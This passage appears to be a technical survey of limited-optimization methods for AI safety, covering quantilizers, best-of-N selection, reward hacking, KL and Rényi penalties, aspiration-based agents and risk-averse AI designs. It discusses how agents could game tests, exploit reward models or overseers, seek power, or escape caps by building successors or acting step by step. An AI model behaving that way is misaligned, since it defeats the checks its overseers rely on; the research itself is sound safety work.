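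The cap does not grow with the length of the task, because it applies to shares of time. But the protection depends on what the designers count as a state. If a state records only whether the trader doubled the bet today, the cap allows far more runs of ten doublings than the trader would ever make. If it records the total stake, a stake of 1,024 times the original is a very rare state, and the agent can spend hardly any time in it. But recording more of the past multiplies the number of states, and even an efficient method is too slow if there are astronomically many. The designers also need to know where each action leads and how often the trusted source visits each state, which is realistic for an agent in a warehouse but not for one working on the open internet.

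### Where the base distribution comes from

Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted base distribution would come from, and how anyone would estimate its hidden harms or choose q. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn considers the most natural source, a language model trained on human text. An engineer could ask the model many times how a good person would carry out a task, then choose from the best answers.

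Even a single answer might come from the wrong sort of person, since people who do harm often think of themselves as good. Drawing more samples increases the risk. A search through many answers for an outstanding biology plan may find an ordinary biologist's best idea, or it may find a plan by someone more capable than anyone alive today, whose discovery has dangerous side effects. At worst, the model may imitate a deceptive AI that is pretending to be a good biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer becomes more powerful than the underlying model only to the extent that it becomes more dangerous.

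One reader objected to this comparison because a quantilizer is meant to be safer than a maximizer, not safer than the model it draws from. The objection is fair, but the reader also thought an unsafe training distribution was a more serious problem than the trade-off between power and safety.

Quantilization can also be risky when harmful plans are rare overall. Suppose that 99% of a model's plans achieve nothing, 0.9% work safely and 0.1% work but do serious harm. A single random plan has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. But one in ten of the plans that work is harmful, so a 0.01-quantilizer that ranks plans by whether they work has a 10% chance of choosing a harmful one. A person who keeps asking the model for plans until one succeeds runs the same risk. A test of a few hundred random plans would probably find no more than one harmful plan, so designers would have to test the plans that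 score well to learn whether quantilization is safe.

Jermyn also objects to the amount of computation required, which doubles each time q is halved, and expects that a larger model, or one trained for longer, would improve performance with less computation. The same reader suggested training a second model on the selected answers, so that developers run the search only once. Carey's networks worked in a similar way.

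Another reader proposed training the model on its own output, so that the standard for fairly good research rises over time. If each round kept only the top tenth of the answers, the cap would multiply as it does over repeated steps, and after five rounds an action could be 100,000 times as likely as in the original model. Jermyn thought this might be better than asking directly for superhuman research, but was not reassured, because a series of small improvements could still lead from an average human to a dangerous AI.

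### Is a quantilizer just a weak maximizer?

Picking one item from a list of 1,024 takes ten bits of information. In the same sense, a quantilizer's choice takes log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and about ten for q = 0.001. Some critics therefore regard a quantilizer as a maximizer that can output only a few bits. They argue that researchers have already considered restricting an AI's output as a way to control it and found this unsatisfactory, so quantilizers should fail too.

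The argument for this equivalence has two parts. If a computer generates a numbered list of 1,024 random plans, a maximizer with ten bits of output can name the best one, which will usually be about as good as a plan from the top thousandth of all plans. Conversely, if the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, any plan that a maximizer can describe in ten bits has a probability of roughly one in a thousand, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q can do at least as well.

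But the two systems are equivalent only in how high they score. The second half of the argument assumes that the base distribution gives every short computer program, including harmful ones, a fair chance. Using ten bits to select one of 1,024 plans by human traders cannot produce a plan that no human trader would make, while a short command typed into a computer might start almost anything. The objection is therefore good against drawing from the top of all possible plans, but much weaker against drawing from the top of what careful people do. Counting bits also shows the danger of repeated draws, since ten draws with q = 0.1 amount to about 33 bits, enough to single out one plan in ten billion.

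A similar distinction applies to the mathematics of power-seeking. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates its argument with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to rank these three outcomes, and a fruit comes first in four of them. Most goals therefore give a maximizer a reason to stay alive, and in richer settings to gain resources and keep its options open.

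Turner and Tadepalli prove that quantilizers have the same tendency, but they assume a base distribution that makes every outcome equally likely. With q = 2/3, for example, a quantilizer draws from the top two outcomes. If the ghost is one of them, as it is in four of the six rankings, death and survival are equally likely. In the other two rankings, Pac-Man always survives, so no ranking makes death more likely than survival. But an agent that ignores the scores and picks one of the three outcomes at random also survives two-thirds of the time. The result holds mainly because survival leads to more outcomes than death does.

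People are more likely to take some actions than others. If careful people seize control of something in one case out of 1,000, a 0.1-quantilizer based on them does so at most once in 100, whatever its goal and however many ways there are to do it. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem does not overturn that limit. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues more generally that such theorems do not establish the kind of power-seeking that arguments about existential risk rely on.

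Demski and Garrabrant worry instead that a quantilizer might not remain one. A capable system that rewrites itself or builds a successor has no special reason to keep the same way of making decisions. MIRI answers that people hardly ever hand their decisions to a maximizer. That answer works when the system makes a single draw over a whole course of action. But building a successor might take ten ordinary steps, such as renting a server or copying some code, and an engineer might take each one time in ten. A system that makes a new draw at each step could take all ten if each looked useful.

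### The cost in performance

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges, without measurements, that limiting optimization reduces performance too much. It also acknowledges that most of the designs it discusses alongside this approach had not yet been tested in frontier systems, and calls for experiments on whether they can be competitive.

The objection is more convincing for long tasks than for short ones. On a single step with scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, a 0.1-quantilizer averages 9.5, so it loses almost nothing. In the ten-step example, one draw over whole plans with the same q averaged only 66 out of 100. AI agents now often take on software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a company would struggle to sell an agent that did them only slightly better than the person it copied.

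Recent theory gives a reason to accept some of this loss. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that maximize a fixed proxy for how good the outcome is. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one that knows nothing about its goal or its surroundings. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent acting at random would get almost no changes accepted, so it could do little damage, but a far more capable agent could do a great deal if it pursued the wrong goal. To avoid the problem with a better proxy, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

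Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results. They do not study quantilizers, and the right amount may be hard to find. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can know in advance when further optimization will become harmful. It proposes leaving a safety margin by stopping training early or by using a model too small to optimize further. The same uncertainty makes it hard to choose q.

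*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that optimizing less also does not make a bad proxy reliable. If the proxy is unrelated to what people want, a quantilizer performs no better on average than the source it copies, and it may do up to 1/q times as much hidden harm.

*MONA* (2025), which lists quantilization among the alternatives, describes the exception to DeepMind's remark about untested designs. Its training method deals with combinations of steps differently, by training an agent to optimize one step at a time. For example, an agent might first write tests for a program and then write the program. Ordinary training can teach it to write tests that are easy to cheat, because it benefits from them later. Under MONA, an overseer rewards the tests for how useful they look, and the agent earns nothing at that step for making the next one easier.

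In experiments with language-model agents, this method prevented that kind of gaming. It needs no base distribution, and the agent can optimize each step without limit. But it needs an overseer who can recognise a good step, and DeepMind warns that a very powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval. A quantilizer would still cap how often such an agent took a harmful step, which approval alone does not do.

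## Random selection among a language model's answers

At each step, a language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a probability and picks one at random, so one question can produce thousands of different answers. Developers who want to quantilize single answers can use the model's distribution over answers as the base distribution. They then need only a way to score the samples and a rule for choosing among them.

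The usual rule is best-of-N. The developer generates N answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This takes much less computation than retraining the language model, and the selection involves no randomness once the answers have been generated.

### Why the winner is overrated

The winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the item most, and so pays too much. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, point out that best-of-N has the same "winner's curse". If an answer's quality and the error in its score both follow the standard bell curve, the winning answer's average quality rises with N, but its score exceeds its quality by an average of 1.1 when N is 10, 1.8 when N is 100 and 2.3 when N is 1,000.

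The problem gets worse if the reward model badly overrates a few answers. Suppose 99% of a model's answers have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores these correctly. The other 1% are worthless, but the reward model gives them the top score.

| N | Chance that a worthless answer wins | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.59 |
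| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.01 |

The average score keeps rising down the table, but true quality peaks at an N of about 10 and then falls. Researchers call this kind of decline reward hacking.

### The cap that best-of-N already obeys

Best-of-N can select an answer only if it is among the N that the model generates. If the model gives an answer with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in N samples is at most N · p. Best-of-N therefore makes no answer more than N times as likely as it is in a single sample, and best-of-10 has the same probability cap as a 0.1-quantilizer.

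The two methods use the cap differently. Suppose we replace each score with its percentile among all the answers the model might give, written as a number u between 0 and 1. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by

N · u^(N−1).

Choosing the highest-scoring of N = 10 sampled answers multiplies an answer's probability by ten at the top of the score distribution, by 3.9 at the 90th percentile and by 0.02 at the median. A 0.1-quantilizer multiplies the probability of every answer above the 90th percentile by ten and of every answer below it by zero, which gives it a higher average score than choosing the best of ten.

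It also moves further from the original model by another common measure, the KL divergence. For a new distribution P and an original distribution Q, this is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln[P(y) / Q(y)],

summed over all answers y. It averages the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become, over the answers that P gives, and its unit is the nat. Every answer a 0.1-quantilizer can give is ten times likelier than before, so its KL divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. For best-of-N it is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

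| Method | Average score percentile | Probability cap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 0.91 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.95 | 10 | 2.30 |
| Best-of-19 | 0.95 | 19 | 2.00 |

Best-of-19 reaches the same average percentile as the quantilizer with a smaller KL divergence but almost twice the cap. If the main concern is a rare disaster, the quantilizer is better, because its lower cap puts a tighter limit on how likely any one answer can become.

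Sriraman and Block propose what is in effect a sampled quantilizer. For a cap of M, the developer draws at random from the N/M highest-scoring of N answers. With M = 10 and ten answers, the top tenth is a single answer, so the method is the same as best-of-10. With 100 answers, the chosen answer's average percentile rises to 0.946, and with 1,000 it is almost 0.95. In the example with worthless answers, a draw from the top tenth of a large batch averages about 0.86 in quality, slightly better than best-of-10. More importantly, the quality does not collapse if the developer generates more answers.

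The guarantee concerns the win rate, the chance that the chosen answer beats a random answer from the original model. According to the reward model, a draw from the top tenth wins 95% of the time. If the reward model misjudges 1% of random pairs, the cap limits the overstatement to 10 × 1%, or 10 percentage points, so the true win rate is at least about 85% however many answers the developer generates. For best-of-100, the same calculation allows an overstatement of up to 100 × 1%, or 100 percentage points, so it gives no guarantee.

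In a win rate, a disastrous answer counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly clumsy one, so the guarantee is of little use against rare, serious harm. To protect against that, a developer would need the limit on expected hidden harm that Taylor proved for quantilizers. Sriraman and Block also prove that ordinary best-of-N, with a well-chosen N, is close to the best possible method by win rate. They expect it to remain the dominant method where developers do not mind tuning N, because their own version requires tuning M.

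### Soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N also generates N answers and draws one of them at random, but gives better-rated answers a higher chance. If answer i has score rᵢ, its chance is

exp(β · rᵢ) / Σ exp(β · rⱼ), summed over all N answers.

The setting β controls how strongly the scores affect the choice. Suppose three answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. With β = 0, each has a one-in-three chance of being chosen. With β = 5, the chances are 57%, 35% and 8%. With β = 50, the first answer is chosen 99.3% of the time, so the method is almost the same as ordinary best-of-N.

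Unlike a quantilizer, this rule depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If a fourth answer exploits the reward model and scores 3.0, it is chosen more than 99.99% of the time even with β = 5. Soft best-of-N can still make an answer at most N times as likely as it would be from the language model alone, because the answer has to be in the batch. But within the batch, one very large scoring error can make the choice nearly certain. A draw from the top tenth would not favor that answer over the others in the top tenth.

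As N grows, soft best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β · r) and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) cites a proof that the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The tilted distribution has the highest average score possible for a given KL divergence from the original model, just as the quantilizer has the highest for a given cap. Nobody can sample from the tilted distribution directly, because the rescaling requires a sum over every text the model could write.

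Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and β. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. It draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates one more answer than that number, and always keeps the one with the highest score. When scores are percentiles, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for any method with the same average score. With μ = 9, it generates ten answers on average, reaches an average percentile of 0.90 and has a cap of 10, so it behaves much like best-of-10.

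### Finding the point where more search hurts

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem on the "inevitability" of reward hacking. According to the theorem, as a developer raises N in best-of-N or μ in Best-of-Poisson, the average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once. If true quality rises with the score among low-scoring answers but falls with it among the highest-scoring ones, the average first improves and then declines. If true quality rises with the score throughout, raising N or μ always improves the average. Reward hacking is therefore inevitable only under a condition on the reward model's errors.

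They state the theorem for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is good only if its score lies between the 70th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th. Best-of-N then gives a good answer 20% of the time with N = 1, 43% with N = 5, 7% with N = 30 and 63% with N = 1,000, so the chance of a good answer rises, falls and then rises again. The conclusion does hold when true quality has a single peak as the score rises, which is the case people usually have in mind.

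HedgeTune, their tuning method, looks for that turning point. A developer first collects a sample of answers with both a reward-model score and a trusted measure of quality, perhaps from a better but more expensive model. HedgeTune converts the scores to percentiles and finds the setting at which the slope of average true quality is zero. For best-of-N, this means solving

∫ quality(u) · (1 + N · ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0, taken from u = 0 to u = 1.

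For soft best-of-N, the right β is the one at which a higher score is no longer associated with higher quality among the answers the method selects.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the reward model's scores wrong only for the highest-scoring ones. When its scores were wrong for the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. Part of that gain comes from tuning β but not N, since a developer who tuned N would have chosen a smaller value.

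A more realistic experiment used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. An established reward model stood in for true quality, and the researchers trained much smaller models to imitate its preferences, in some cases with a quarter of the training labels wrong. Tuning β found the peak whenever there was one. When a small model consistently gave worse answers higher scores, the best β was zero, which means picking an answer at random regardless of score.

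Tuning can only correct for errors that appear in the sample. In the example where 1% of answers are worthless but score highest, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of including none of them. The reward model would then make no errors on the sample, so HedgeTune would recommend the largest possible N.

Wang and colleagues extend the method to several scoring models at once. They fit a weight for each model to a small sample of answers whose quality is known, and the weight can be negative if a model tends to score bad answers higher than good ones. Adding models helps much less if they make the same mistakes. In a simple case with equally good models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten models are only as useful as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that figure above two.

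### A test on robots

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier simulates each one and scores it for progress and safety, for instance whether the arm would touch a person's hand. The researchers ran 60 tasks ten times each and deliberately put errors into the verifier's simulation.

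With a perfect verifier, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With faulty verifiers, an average of 47.0% were completed safely and 9.1% had a violation, so choosing the best of 75 still helped overall but lost most of the safety benefit. Some tasks went much worse. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda, its success rate fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75, though each figure comes from only ten attempts.

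The next table compares best-of-75 with soft selection among 75 candidates, using a β that did well for each type of error.

| Error in the verifier | Best-of-75: safe completion | Best-of-75: violations | β | Soft: safe completion | Soft: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions off by about 10 cm | 44.5% | 9.8% | 2 | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% | 16 | 53.0% | 5.2% |
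| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% | 8 | 52.2% | 7.2% |

Khattar and colleagues call this a "modest mitigation". No single β was best on both measures for every type of error, and a developer would not know in advance which error the verifier had. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so chance could easily move it by two or three percentage points. Two of the soft results are higher than the perfect verifier's 49.8%. This may be due to chance or to the score, which covers only the next few steps and is therefore a proxy even when the simulation is accurate.

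They also fitted the weights for safety and progress, following Wang and colleagues. On a group of difficult tasks near people, with an arm that responded too strongly, soft selection among 75 candidates safely completed 68% of attempts with the original weights and 86% with the fitted ones. Violations fell from 12% to 4%. The fitted weights also changed how sharply selection favoured high scores, which may explain part of the difference. The improvement was small across all held-out tasks with the same error, and both measures got worse with an arm that responded too weakly.

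A stricter safety rule would not have solved the problem. When the researchers rejected every movement that the verifier predicted to be unsafe, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe movement rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. A larger search finds more movements that the verifier wrongly predicts to be safe. The robot also chooses again after every five control steps and can take 200 steps, so one task can involve up to 40 selections. Even a strict cap on each selection would be a weak limit on the whole task, as with a quantilizer that makes a new draw at every step.

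### Marking down unusual answers

A developer can also correct the scores and leave out the lottery. Reward models make their worst mistakes on answers unlike those in their training data, so Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the score of unusual answers. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The prediction is good for familiar kinds of answer and poor for strange ones, so its error serves as a measure of strangeness. The method then picks the answer with the highest value of

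score − λ · prediction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This approach, called pessimism, follows the Bayesian advice to mark down suspicious options and take the best of what remains.

They tested it with a small language model on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied hard reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The second network was trained only on answers to grade-school problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

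| Selection by | GSM8K: best N | GSM8K: N = 512 | MATH-500: best N | MATH-500: N = 512 | BigBench-Hard: best N | BigBench-Hard: N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

Pessimism prevented most of the decline on grade-school problems. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked better than combining the two, which shows how misleading the reward model had become. Some of the gain may come from catching answers that lack the required format, which a penalty for strangeness can do without detecting bad reasoning. On one question, a long, wrong answer that ignored the format fell from first place to 996th out of 1,000, while on another, a short, correct answer rose from 976th to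 first.

The versions of the second network that predicted the reward model's representation most closely led to fewer correct answers, apparently because they also predicted it well for strange answers.

Yu and colleagues criticize methods that keep the whole distribution of answers close to the original model's, arguing that these methods treat all unusual answers alike and so reject some better ones. The criticism also applies to quantilizers, since the cap limits a rare excellent answer as strictly as a rare harmful one. But pessimism also lowers the score of an excellent answer that looks strange, and it doesn't protect against a bad answer that looks ordinary.

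The example with 1% worthless answers shows when each approach is better. Suppose a penalty moves some of the worthless answers to the bottom of the ranking and leaves the others at the top.

| Worthless answers caught | Average quality, best-of-500 | Average quality, random draw from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Half | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.95 |

A penalty that catches half of them hardly helps best-of-500, because one of the other half still ranks first nearly every time. Taking the top answer becomes as good as drawing at random only when the penalty catches about 99% of them. The two methods also work together, as the right-hand column shows, because the probability cap holds for any ranking, including one adjusted by a penalty.

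### The penalty used in training

Developers use reward models in training too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their preferences. They then train the language model to score well, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The training aims to maximize

average score − (1/β) · KL(new model ‖ original model).

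The ideal result is the same tilted distribution that soft best-of-N approximates. Without the penalty, the model could start giving strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

A limit on KL divergence is a much weaker guarantee than a probability cap, because it limits an average over all answers. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million times and the new model gives it 1% of the time. The answer becomes 10,000 times likelier, but if nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. Best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 1.40 nats and can give that answer at most ten times in a million, but another model with the same KL divergence could give it 13% of the time.

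Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that limiting a model's KL divergence from the original model can fail badly when scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t². A model that raises the chance of a score above 10,000 from one in 100 million to 1% adds at least about 100 to its average score, with a KL divergence of 0.13 nats. It could instead raise the chance of a score above a million from one in a trillion to one in 10,000, which also adds at least about 100 but with a KL divergence of only 0.002 nats. They proved that for any heavy-tailed score, there is a model with an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the enormous scores are errors, such a model is no better than the original, because almost all its answers are the same as the original's.

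The penalty does work if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts that one of them would overrate. Giving the best of these texts 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence from the language model by about 13 nats for a tiny gain in score, because the language model would almost never have written it. However, they thought the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

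Drawing at random from the top-scoring answers does not prevent over-optimization if the pool is too small. Kwa and colleagues also studied choosing at random among all answers that score above a threshold. If the scoring errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, average quality falls back to the original model's level as the threshold rises, and a quantilizer with a very small q would do no better.

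In 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, proposed replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on large increases in probability. For an order α above 1 it is

D_α(P ‖ Q) = [1/(α − 1)] · ln Σ P(y)^α · Q(y)^(1−α).

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL divergence. As α approaches infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest factor by which any answer's probability increases, so limiting it is equivalent to a probability cap. The table shows how often a model could give the one-in-a-million answer if each measure in turn were limited to 1.40 nats.

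| Measure limited to 1.40 nats | Highest possible chance of the answer |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 13% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.17% |
| Rényi divergence of order 10 | 14 in a million |
| Largest increase (probability cap) | 4 in a million |

Zhang and colleagues proved that a limit on Rényi divergence limits the average score for a wide class of heavy-tailed scores that excludes power laws such as 1/t². They also showed that, under the same conditions, best-of-N avoids the worst failure and its average score grows only slowly with N.

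They then trained a language model with a small reward model and judged the results with a stronger one. To give the scores heavy tails, they raised the size of each score to a power of up to ten, which kept the order of the answers but stretched the extremes. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's rating of the answers first rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off. In a second experiment, they trained a model to produce sequences, often nonsense, that exploited a reward model's weaknesses, and the pattern was similar.

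The setup of these experiments somewhat favours Rényi penalties. The researchers gave every penalty the same weight, but Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence and grows with the order, so the Rényi runs had a heavier penalty. A stronger KL penalty might also have stopped the training before the collapse. The heavy tails in the first experiment were artificial, and the researchers accept that common reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

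Both penalties and caps also depend on the original model being trustworthy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when that model only imitates a trusted person. Suppose the person would never take a certain action, but the imitator is unsure and gives it a probability of 1%. A new model that matches the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite one from the person. A 0.1-quantilizer based on the imitator could take the action 10% of the time without exceeding its cap.

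Such uncertainty is greatest in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analysed an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter explanations more weight. Suppose an event occurs that is easy to describe but never happened in the training data. One explanation that fits all the data is that the person behaves normally until this event and then pursues the highest possible reward. This explanation is only slightly longer than the true one, so the imitator gives it some weight. A trained agent can then start pursuing reward, and its total KL divergence from the imitator stays limited however long it continues. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before run out extremely slowly.

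They also trained an agent from a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, and found that it exploited the model's tendency not to assign very low probabilities to simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading probability over everything the person might do. They could not test it because its exact form would take an impossible amount of computation.

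## Agents that aim for a set level instead of a maximum

Quantilizers and soft best-of-N still favour high scores and only limit how strongly they do so. Other designs give the agent a target level and try to remove its reason to exceed it.

### Good enough can still be extreme

Satisficing means accepting any option that reaches a threshold. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word in the 1950s to describe how people choose when they cannot compare every option. The idea sounds safe for AI because an agent that needs a 5% return does not need a plan that returns 1,000%.

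Suppose an AI manages a fund and has three plans. Buying bonds returns 2%, ordinary trading returns 10%, and a scheme that crashes the market returns 1,000%. A satisficer with a threshold of 5% rejects the bonds and accepts either of the other two. Its rule does not favour ordinary trading over the crash. *Aspiration-based designs 2*, a post by the SatisfIA research project, notes that a satisficer "would thus still be happy to maximize".

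Uncertainty can make this worse. Suppose ordinary trading has a 95% chance of reaching a 5% return in a given year, and the crash has a 99.9% chance. An agent that maximizes its chance of reaching 5%, rather than the return itself, will choose the crash.

### Passing a target down to each step

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give the agent a goal called an aspiration. This is a range within which the expected total of some measure should fall. An expected total far above the range is as much of a failure as one far below it.

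In the simplest case the range is a single number. If the fund's target is 5% and the agent considers only bonds and ordinary trading, it trades with probability

p = (target − lower return) / (higher return − lower return) = (5 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 3/8.

It buys bonds the other 5/8 of the time, so its average return is 5/8 × 2 + 3/8 × 10 = 5. The averaging argument is not an objection to this draw, because the agent wants exactly 5 and neither plan gives that by itself.

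A longer task needs a target at every step. The basic version works as follows:

1. For each available action, the agent calculates the lowest and highest total it could still expect afterwards.
2. It gives each action its own target, which is the current target if that lies within the action's range and the nearest end of the range if it does not.
3. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current one and another whose target is at or above it, and draws between them with the probability p given above.
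4. Once it sees the result, it sets a new target at the same relative position within the range that is now possible.

In an example from *Aspiration-based designs 2*, a household robot has to bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take a bus that arrives before closing time on two days out of three. The market sells apples in packs of three, and the robot can buy one pack or two. If it takes the bus, it can expect between 2 and 4 apples, so its target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way up the range. If the bus arrives in time, the range becomes 3 to 6, and a quarter of the way up is 3.75. The robot therefore buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4.

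| Policy | No apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw between walking and staying at home | 17% | 83% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Take the bus | 33% | 50% | 17% | 2.5 |
| Draw once between buying as many as possible and buying none | 58% | 0% | 42% | 2.5 |

The method in the list produces the first two policies. The third is a cruder way to reach the same average. A proof that works backwards from the last step shows that the method always hits the target if the target is achievable and the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions.

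Dima and colleagues extend this to several measures. For example, an instruction to buy ten apples or oranges for at most €1 each involves the number of apples, the number of oranges and the cost, so the target is a region in three dimensions. With d measures, the agent first computes d + 1 reference policies whose average results surround a point in that region. At each step, it chooses one action freely and others that pull the average back towards the target. It then picks among these actions at random, giving the freely chosen one the highest probability that keeps the average inside the region.

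### An average does not rule out disasters

The fund manager could also reach its 5% target on average by choosing at random between buying bonds and crashing the market, with a probability of 3/998, or about 0.3%, of causing the crash. If a careful human trader would cause one once in a million decisions, the agent is about 3,000 times as likely to do it. A 0.1-quantilizer based on the same trader would be at most ten times as likely as the trader to do it.

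The target limits how often the agent can choose plans with enormous returns, since choosing them often would push the average above 5%. But it places no special limit on a harmful plan that returns 10%, which the agent could choose three times in eight. Extreme results in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. *Aspiration-based designs 2* describes an agent whose task is to return the global temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could reach that level on average by choosing at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

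The step-by-step method avoids that single draw at the start, but it can still lead to extremes. If the agent takes an action whose range doesn't include the current target, it must maximize or minimize from then on. For instance, the robot that walks to the market has to buy as few apples as it can.

Safety therefore depends on which of the many suitable actions the agent chooses to mix. Dima and colleagues suggest several secondary criteria:

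- **Low variance.** This favours the robot's draw between walking and staying at home, which has a standard deviation of 1.1 apples, over the bus, which has one of 2.1.
- **Low disordering potential.** This measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world if it malfunctioned or tried to. In a world without chance events, it is the logarithm of the number of courses of action still open to the agent, so a position with 1,000 of them scores 6.9 and one with ten scores 2.3.
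- **Closeness to a default policy.** The agent might learn this policy by watching people. The measure is KL divergence, which is a weaker safeguard than a probability cap.

These criteria are proxies too, so Dima and colleagues advise against simply minimizing them. They propose combining the criteria into one danger score g and choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(−β · g). Soft best-of-N uses the same rule with the sign reversed. They add that choosing at random among suitable actions is itself a safeguard, as it is for quantilizers, though again it helps only if few of those actions are harmful.

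The main objection is that safety depends almost entirely on the secondary criteria, which don't take into account what people value. For example, quietly overcharging every customer by the same amount is predictable, has low variance and leaves few options open. The project responds in *Aspiration-based designs 1* with the working hypothesis that it may be impossible to write down any function that is safe to maximize, but that general criteria, such as how much an agent changes its surroundings, could make it more cautious in many situations. This response is more convincing for disasters that transform the world than for ordinary harm such as overcharging.

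The design also fits poorly with current AI. The project assumes that programmers write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from the agent's knowledge of the world, which rules out using one large neural network for everything. The project's defence is that some leading researchers favour modular systems. Designers would still have to choose a safe target, and if *Take Goodhart Seriously* is right that nobody can tell in advance where harm begins, they cannot be sure that a given target is below that point.

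Tests of the design have barely addressed safety. Dima and colleagues measured how quickly a computer finds the reference policies in small, randomly generated decision problems, and the number of attempts it needed seemed to grow in proportion to the number of measures. In spring 2024, about a dozen people were working on the project for a few hours a week and had no clear conclusions. In *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, the project's leader, Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, described plans for trials in safety-relevant environments. He has also worked on a different approach, described in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025).

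### Making each extra dollar worth less

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes a way to restrain AI agents that needs no draw. It addresses the danger that an AI with the wrong goals might try to seize power. Developers would train AIs to value each additional dollar, or other resource, less than the one before, and would then pay them to cooperate. The suggested utility of a wealth of w dollars is

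u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where α sets how averse to risk the AI is. With α = 0.01, $100 is worth 0.63, $500 is worth 0.993, and no amount is worth more than 1. This AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, because 0.33 is more than half of 0.63. But it would not always play safe. It would turn down a certain $5 for a 75% chance of $600.

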